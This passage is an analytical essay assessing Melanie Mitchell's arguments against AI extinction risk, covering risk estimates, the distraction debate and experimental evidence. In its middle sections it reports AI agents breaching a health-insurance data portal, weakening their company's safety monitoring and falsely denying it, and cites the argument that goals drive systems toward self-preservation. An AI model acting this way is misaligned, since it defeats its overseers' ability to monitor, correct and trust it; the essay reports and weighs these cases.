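Mitchell's case is much stronger on probabilities. Von Wendt says she refused to give a number in the debate, though he lists her position as "negligible". LeCun thought the risk was about as small as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt originally said Bengio put existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and that he had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

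Estimates of extinction risk have become more prominent since then, but their basis hasn't improved much. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Hinton has estimated 10% to 20%.

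Axios' companion article, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that there is no scientific way to work out these odds, which is consistent with Mitchell's view. Insurers can price fire risk using records of past fires, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superintelligence. The estimates are personal judgements, and giving them as percentages makes them look more precise than they are.

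However, this applies to low estimates as well, since "negligible" is also a claim about probability, and a very confident one. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 lives, while a 1% chance means 80 million. Somebody who doesn't know which is closer has a good reason to find out, and probably to take precautions in the meantime. Mitchell needed an argument that the chance is close to zero, and the lack of a good method for calculating it is not such an argument.

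She did have a reason for doubt in the history of the field, since researchers in the 1950s and 1960s also predicted superintelligent machines and were wrong. Tegmark answered that experts had more recently erred in the other direction, since most had thought a few years earlier that machines were decades away from mastering language. Progress since 2023 favours Tegmark on this point. Past bad forecasts are a reason to be unsure when superintelligent machines will arrive, but they don't justify assuming that the date is far off.

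Mitchell also suspected the motives behind the warnings. She told The Hub that it is "great marketing to say that your AI system is powerful enough to destroy humanity". Some people read Hubinger's post in the same way, because Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Hubinger and Coxon probably meant what they said. Admitting that Anthropic has no plan for controlling its future product is unlikely to attract investors, and Coxon had already left both of the companies he was attacking. Mitchell made a better point in the same interview, that people who think their work is changing the world can come to believe their own speculations too strongly. Insiders can therefore be sincere and still be wrong about the odds of extinction.

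### From a typed suggestion to agents that act

The remaining complaint is that nobody had seen machines behave as the warnings describe. This was a strong point in 2023. Mitchell's favourite example was the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker, which the Future of Life Institute had used to defend its letter. News reports said that GPT-4 had hired the worker and lied about why it needed help. Mitchell looked into it and told The Hub that the model "couldn't hire anyone". It had no web access, and a human tester had suggested using TaskRabbit and typed everything in. She said that AI systems "have no agency of their own" and that people project goals onto them because the systems use human language.

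That explanation does not cover what happened in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its own agents, which are models that can carry out a long series of actions on a computer by themselves. In June one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

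People gave these agents tasks but didn't direct each step, and the harmful steps were not part of the instructions. Mitchell may still be right that the agents have no agency in the sense of desires or feelings, but they can choose actions in pursuit of a goal well enough to cause trouble.

Mitchell discussed why chatbots behave this way in her last column in the journal Science, in July 2025, which she introduced in her newsletter under the heading "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing". An explanation in the spirit of her earlier work would trace the behaviour to human writing and human approval, without assuming that the model secretly wants power. A model learns from human writing, which includes plenty of lies and many stories about scheming computers, and a prompt can lead it to continue such a story. Its makers then train it to produce answers that people approve of, which can reward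 a convincing falsehood.

This could well be the right account of some cases, and it is a good reason to be careful with words like "scheming". It is less reassuring about safety, because an agent that switches off its monitoring is no longer monitored, whether it was imitating a character or had been rewarded too strongly for finishing the job. The explanation does matter for fixing the problem, since engineers might change the training data in the first case and the rewards in the second. Bengio argued in 2023 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep itself running and to control its surroundings, and that argument doesn't depend on machines having human feelings either.

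The 2026 cases are therefore evidence for part of the mechanism, since they show AI systems doing harmful things that nobody asked for and sometimes interfering with the people and tools meant to catch them. The cases contain no evidence of a lasting plan against humanity, or of an agent that people could not stop. OpenAI discovered enough about the incidents to publish them, and the damage was small. Extinction would require systems that could defeat a determined human response all over the world, and a misbehaving agent at OpenAI is very weak evidence about whether AI could do that.

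In October 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, which supports Mitchell's view of existing systems. But its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Mitchell's reassurance in Toronto also rested mostly on what AI could not do, so it gets weaker as models become more capable.

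## Do warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Mitchell also believed that talk of extinction does damage even if the danger never arrives, because it takes attention away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias, false information and misplaced trust. Brauner and Chan, two academics who had helped collect signatures for the extinction statement, wrote in TIME in August 2023 that this was the most common objection to it they had heard. In the first months, both sides mostly asserted their views without evidence. Some evidence now exists, but it covers only part of the objection.

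### Mitchell's list and her claim

In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell listed her own concerns. Systems like GPT-4 and the image generator Dall-E pick up racial and gender biases from their training data and can magnify them. Chatbots write fluently, but nobody can rely on them to tell the truth, and people can use them to mass-produce disinformation. The companies that profit from these systems often keep quiet about how they built them and what safeguards they use. People also trust chatbots too much and see intentions in them, as Senator Murphy did.

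Mitchell told El País in April 2024 that putting all the focus on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". She had not quite said this in the post a year earlier. Asked whether society was adequately addressing today's threats, she answered "Yes", but said the law has trouble keeping up with technology, and mentioned the European Union's AI Act and the American lawsuits over copyright.

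These two answers are hard to reconcile. If society was coping with present harms a year after the three appeals, the appeals can't have distracted it very much. She was giving an unprepared reply in an interview rather than a considered position, but she also gave no example of a harm neglected because of talk about extinction.

Her claim depends on one she made just before it, that AI destroying humanity is "very unlikely and speculative". People call something a distraction only if they already think it matters less than whatever it distracts from. If the chance of extinction is substantial, moving some attention to it from biased software could be the right thing to do. The distraction argument therefore can't show that the risk is small, and it adds something only for people who have already concluded that it is. In June 2023, the journal Nature ran an editorial telling people to stop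 talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* answered it on grounds of risk management.

Margaret Mitchell, not Melanie Mitchell, gave Reuters the much-quoted line about the pause letter: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

### Who is to blame when a machine does harm?

Margaret Mitchell was also one of the four researchers who wrote the response to the pause letter that Melanie Mitchell said she "most resonated with". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) published it on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. Their earlier paper had compared language models to "stochastic parrots", which string words together according to probability without any grasp of their meaning. The four objected to the Future of Life Institute citing that paper in support of its letter.

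The four argued that phrases in the letter like "powerful digital minds" lead people to think a sentient being is behind the text on the screen. People who believe this trust the text more than they should. They also see the machine as the one acting and overlook the company that built it, although accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". The four wanted laws that force companies to label synthetic media, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* also calls on regulators to prevent exploitative labour practices.

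The point about trust is plausible, but the one about blame is weaker, because people can think something has a will of its own and still hold somebody else responsible for it. For example, they hold a dog's owner responsible when the dog decides to bite. The Future of Life Institute used the phrase "digital minds" and, in the same letter, asked for legal liability for harm that AI causes. A company might well try to excuse itself by saying that its system acted alone, but the people warning about extinction did not offer that excuse.

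The two groups also agreed on more than their tone suggested. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes Gebru and her co-authors as supporting some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks on synthetic media, though they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" had overshadowed these.

### Four kinds of distraction

"Distraction" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. Warnings about extinction might take public attention, research money or lawmakers' time away from present harms. They might also give AI companies free publicity by making their products sound powerful.

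In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors gave one of the few explanations of how warnings about extinction could draw attention away from present harms. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. That is true, but it doesn't show which topics would get less attention. Attention to AI extinction could replace attention to biased algorithms, or to something unrelated, such as football. It could even increase interest in biased algorithms by making people curious about AI in general.

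In her 2023 post, Mitchell only reported other people's argument that fear helps companies sell AI, but by June, in her interview with The Hub, she was making the argument herself. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) goes further, arguing that the greatest risks of a technology usually come from people who use their control of it to gain wealth and power, and that the executives who signed the extinction statement were best placed to do that.

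Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety replied that societies can manage several risks at once. He told Popular Science, in *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as attending only to them. A week after the extinction statement, the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* argued that different risks often have the same solution. It backed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned mainly with present harms, to make developers legally liable for what their systems do. Such a law would cover harms ranging from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons.

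Some supporters of the pause letter were more worried about the present. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with expert signatories, not all of whom shared the letter's fears about extinction. They also described more immediate problems. One of them, Joe Kwon, would have been happy if the letter had drawn public attention to the risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed.

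This is good evidence that a person can care about both extinction risk and present harms. It doesn't show that institutions will deal with both, because a legislative session has a limited number of days, whatever the members care about.

### A test with headlines

The best evidence is about public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

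Each participant went into one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be, though not every study included all three questions.

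Reading the extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But it did not make them less worried about immediate harms. In the first study, they also rated AI as more capable of causing those, by 0.18 points. The rise in the third study was 0.12 points, which may be due to chance. In all four groups of the third study, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

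One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. A rough calculation from its published figures suggests that it would probably have detected a drop as large as the one in the second study, so I would not put much weight on that drop.

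The experiments are less informative about the effects of months of news coverage, because participants read only five headlines and answered straight away. Rating scales also let people give high scores to everything, whereas a newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to leave something else off. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes was careful to say that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

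Warnings about extinction may not capture attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages on the public and concluded that such warnings had not produced lasting mobilisation. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health increased concern more. If they are right, people who worry about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

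### Money, laws and publicity

Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether the warnings affect research money, lawmakers' time or company publicity. There are only scattered facts about these. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects many of them, quotes Mitchell's El País remark as an example of the distraction argument, and concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported". One co-author, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.

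They point out that organisations working on AI ethics kept getting funded. In August 2023, for example, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount almost quadrupled. This rules out an immediate collapse in funding, but the extinction warnings could still have been a distraction, because ChatGPT had made every AI topic more fashionable and such groups might have received even more without the warnings.

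Government actions in 2023 and 2024 also give little support to the idea that concern about extinction crowded out other concerns. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was a version of the distraction argument, that the bill overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous.

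However, these examples are about laws, and Mitchell's complaint would be about officials' time. California's legislators spent part of a session on the bill that Newsom vetoed. The clearest case of officials spending time on extinction is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk were about subjects connected with existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was reasonable for an international meeting, just as a climate summit focuses on warming and leaves litter to local councils. That may justify the choice, but it still meant spending less time on bias. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there can be trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

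Publicity is the hardest of the four to test. Investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, which seems much more likely than the alarm causing the investment. They add that frightening the public would be a risky sales strategy because it invites regulation. Brauner and Chan answered the charge of advertising by saying that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics with no job in the industry. That answers the charge against the academics, but the executives could still have benefited from signing beside them.

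### What each side wanted done

Mitchell ended her 2023 post with remedies. She wanted the public, and especially policymakers, to understand AI better. She wanted companies to be open about how they train and evaluate their systems, and independent researchers to test those systems, so that nobody has to rely on "just trust us" reports from the firms selling them. She also wanted government support for research into how the models work, with results open to anyone, which she called a "Manhattan Project of intense research", a phrase she borrowed from others.

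Much of this is also in the pause letter, whose text appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The Future of Life Institute asked for outside audits, more interpretable systems and public funding for safety research. An outside evaluator can test the same model for racial bias and for a tendency to disable monitoring. METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report was an independent evaluation of the general kind Mitchell had called for, and it dealt with catastrophic risks.

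Mitchell and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about when outsiders should step in. The institute quoted OpenAI's remark that it might at some point be important to get independent review "before starting to train future systems", and replied that this point had come. It wanted companies to develop powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the risks were manageable. None of Mitchell's remedies would stop a company from training whatever it liked. That approach makes sense if the main dangers are bias and false information, which people can find and correct in a finished product, but much less sense if the first serious failure could leave no chance to correct it, as Yudkowsky feared.

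Mitchell and people worried about extinction also disagree about openness. In a 2024 interview with La Marea, *Melanie Mitchell, experta en inteligencia artificial*, she weighed the risk that open systems help people misuse AI and favoured transparency. Someone worried about extinction could object that publishing the methods behind the most capable models would give them to everyone, including people who would take fewer precautions. Giving auditors confidential access would avoid some of this problem, but it would not create the research programme Mitchell asked for, which would be open to anyone.
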